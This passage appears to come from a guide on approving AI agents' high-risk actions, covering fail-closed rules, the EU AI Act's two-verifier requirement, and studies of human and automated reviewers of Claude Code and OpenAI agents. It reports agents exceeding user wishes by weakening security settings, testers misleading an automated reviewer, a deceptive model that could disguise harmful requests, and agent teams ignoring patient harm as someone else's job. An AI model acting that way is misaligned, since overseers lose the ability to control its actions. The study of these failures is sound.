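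The AARM specification and the Unified Policy Architecture do not include a second opinion and allow either ending the request or holding it.

Ending the request is simpler to get right, because no old approvals remain that could release the action later. But if two overseers each spent an hour reviewing it, that work is lost. A hold keeps their approvals, which helps when the facts change slowly, as when deciding whether to retire an old archive. The saved approvals are much less useful if the facts may soon change, for example if the database may have new users by the next day.

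Escalation is worthwhile when the next person is likely to answer and knows something the panel doesn't. A request that needs a database expert, for example, might go to the deputy expert. Sending it to a busy director may only get it approved faster.

### Two human verifiers under the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act requires two approvals for one use of AI, remote biometric identification. An example is software that recognises a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. An organisation that uses such a system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover software that only confirms that people are who they claim to be, such as a face scan at an office door.

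This is fail-closed, since a verifier's silence doesn't count as confirmation. The article sets no deadline and doesn't cover an agent's request to delete a database.

It also does not state what should happen if one verifier confirms the match and another rejects it. Its literal wording might allow an organisation to keep asking people until two confirm the match. Suppose each verifier wrongly confirms a false match 10% of the time, independently of the others. Two fixed verifiers would both confirm it 1% of the time, but at least two out of five would confirm it 8% of the time. An organisation that wants the full benefit of using two verifiers should choose them in advance and treat a rejection as final unless new evidence appears.

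The two-person requirement has an exemption for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone being detained. The exemption applies only where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law, so a police force can't exempt itself just because the check is inconvenient.

Recital 73 of the Act, which explains the rule, allows the person operating the system to be one of the two verifiers. It also states that automatically logging the two separate checks could be enough, and that the requirement shouldn't cause unnecessary delay. Such a log can show that two people each entered a confirmation, but not that either of them compared the faces.

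The Act's original timetable applied the rule from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for this class of system until 2 December 2027 at the latest, so organisations need to check the amended text for the date that applies to them.

### What an explicit yes is worth

A fail-closed rule protects customers only if approvers have read the request. Anthropic tested how often they do and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

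A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment, approving or rejecting its commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

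Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the dangerous command. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model reviews the commands, blocked 937 (89%) of the same 1,053 commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

#### Adding more inattentive reviewers

Suppose a company requires approval from all of three reviewers who are as inattentive as the average tester. Each approves 86.4% of dangerous commands. If they decide independently, the chance that all three approve is

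0.864³ ≈ 0.64.

About 64% of the dangerous commands would therefore get three explicit approvals, rising to about 86% if the reviewers had already seen 50 prompts.

A panel of five with a threshold of three would be worse, because it can approve a command despite two objections. If everyone answered, 98% of dangerous commands would run. If each reviewer had an 80% chance of answering, 83% would run under fail-closed and 99% under fail-open. Even fail-closed would let most dangerous commands through, and it would stop the rest mainly because reviewers were missing, not because they objected.

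These calculations assume that the reviewers' mistakes are independent, but Anthropic's figures for people and auto mode suggest that their mistakes overlap. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked six that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

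Testers caught about 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, but only about 5% of those it missed. Giving both the testers and auto mode a veto would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. That difference rests on only six commands, so it is uncertain. Still, a tired human reviewer seems to add very little to a good automated one.

#### Reasons for caution

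The testers had little at stake, because they weren't working on their own code and a mistake couldn't destroy anything they cared about. They were also approving routine commands one after another, and nothing marked the dangerous one. An overseer who gets three requests a week, each headed "delete production database", would surely catch more than 13.6% of the bad ones.

The experiment also counted only the bad commands that reviewers let through, so a reviewer who blocked every command would have scored 100%. To compare people with auto mode properly, a company would need to know how often each blocks good actions during the same work.

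Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The same announcement promotes auto mode as a way to let agents work longer without interruption. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to want human review to look bad, although the sample is large and the gap is far too wide to be chance. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

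Figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but a careful reviewer would also approve most commands, because most are probably safe. OpenAI's automated reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it reviews, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

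Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, and found serious unintended harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

#### Automated reviewers have limits too

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI tested their reviewer on invented cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted, for example by weakening security settings. The reviewer refused 90.3% of them. Anthropic's 89% came from different cases, so the two figures don't show which reviewer is better.

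OpenAI's testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer isn't a defence against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless.

Automated review can still make human approvals more valuable by reducing their number. In OpenAI's example of 10,000 actions, the agent's restricted workspace allowed 9,280 without review. The automated reviewer handled the other 720 and refused seven, and the agent found a safer way to continue in four of those cases. Only three requests reached a person. A person has time to read each of three requests, but would be in much the same position as Anthropic's testers if all 720 needed human review.

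The form of the request may also matter. Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but people seem more willing to object to a plan they can understand than to a single line of code. A panel could ask overseers to judge what will happen to the database and its customers, and attach the exact command as evidence.

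### When every overseer relies on the others

Even an attentive overseer may check less carefully on a panel, assuming colleagues will catch any problem. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect among AI agents.

In one experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose between safety and lower costs. The researchers compared a single agent with a team in which a manager divided the work among eight other agents. All agents in a given comparison ran on the same model.

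The teams usually produced less safe programs. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the team's program detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and one to five points for the remaining two. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the same team on a different task.

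#### Why approvals didn't close the gap

Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, which is the most relevant result for an approval panel. In some versions of the experiment, no agent could finish its part until a reviewer had approved it. Srinivasan and colleagues tried dedicated reviewers, peer review among the agents and review by the manager, and also tried telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these versions consistently brought the team back to the single agent's level.

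Records of the agents' work suggest a reason for the gap between teams and single agents. Teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it was missing patients, or fix the problem when they did notice. Some agents saw the harm but treated it as someone else's job. In the sepsis experiment, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The explanation was weaker for the news task, where they consistently accounted for part of the gap with only one of the five models.

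Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety didn't work reliably either. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better. The most dependable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification that the manager shared with everyone before work began.

All the agents were Claude models, and another Claude model classified their behaviour from the transcripts. The agents were also building something together, whereas overseers vote on someone else's request. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about approval panels, and even weaker evidence about human panels.

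#### Naming a lead overseer

The same problem could easily arise on a panel, though. One overseer might check that the database has a backup, another might check that the agent has permission to delete the database, and a third might approve after seeing the other two approvals. The request would then have three approvals, but nobody would have checked whether customers are still using the database.

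A company could name one overseer as the lead for each request, give the lead a short written list of what must be true before the deletion, and require one of the three approvals to come from the lead. The lead's absence would then block the action however many colleagues approved, so the company would need to name a deputy in advance. The other overseers should record their own judgement before seeing the lead's, or they may copy it.
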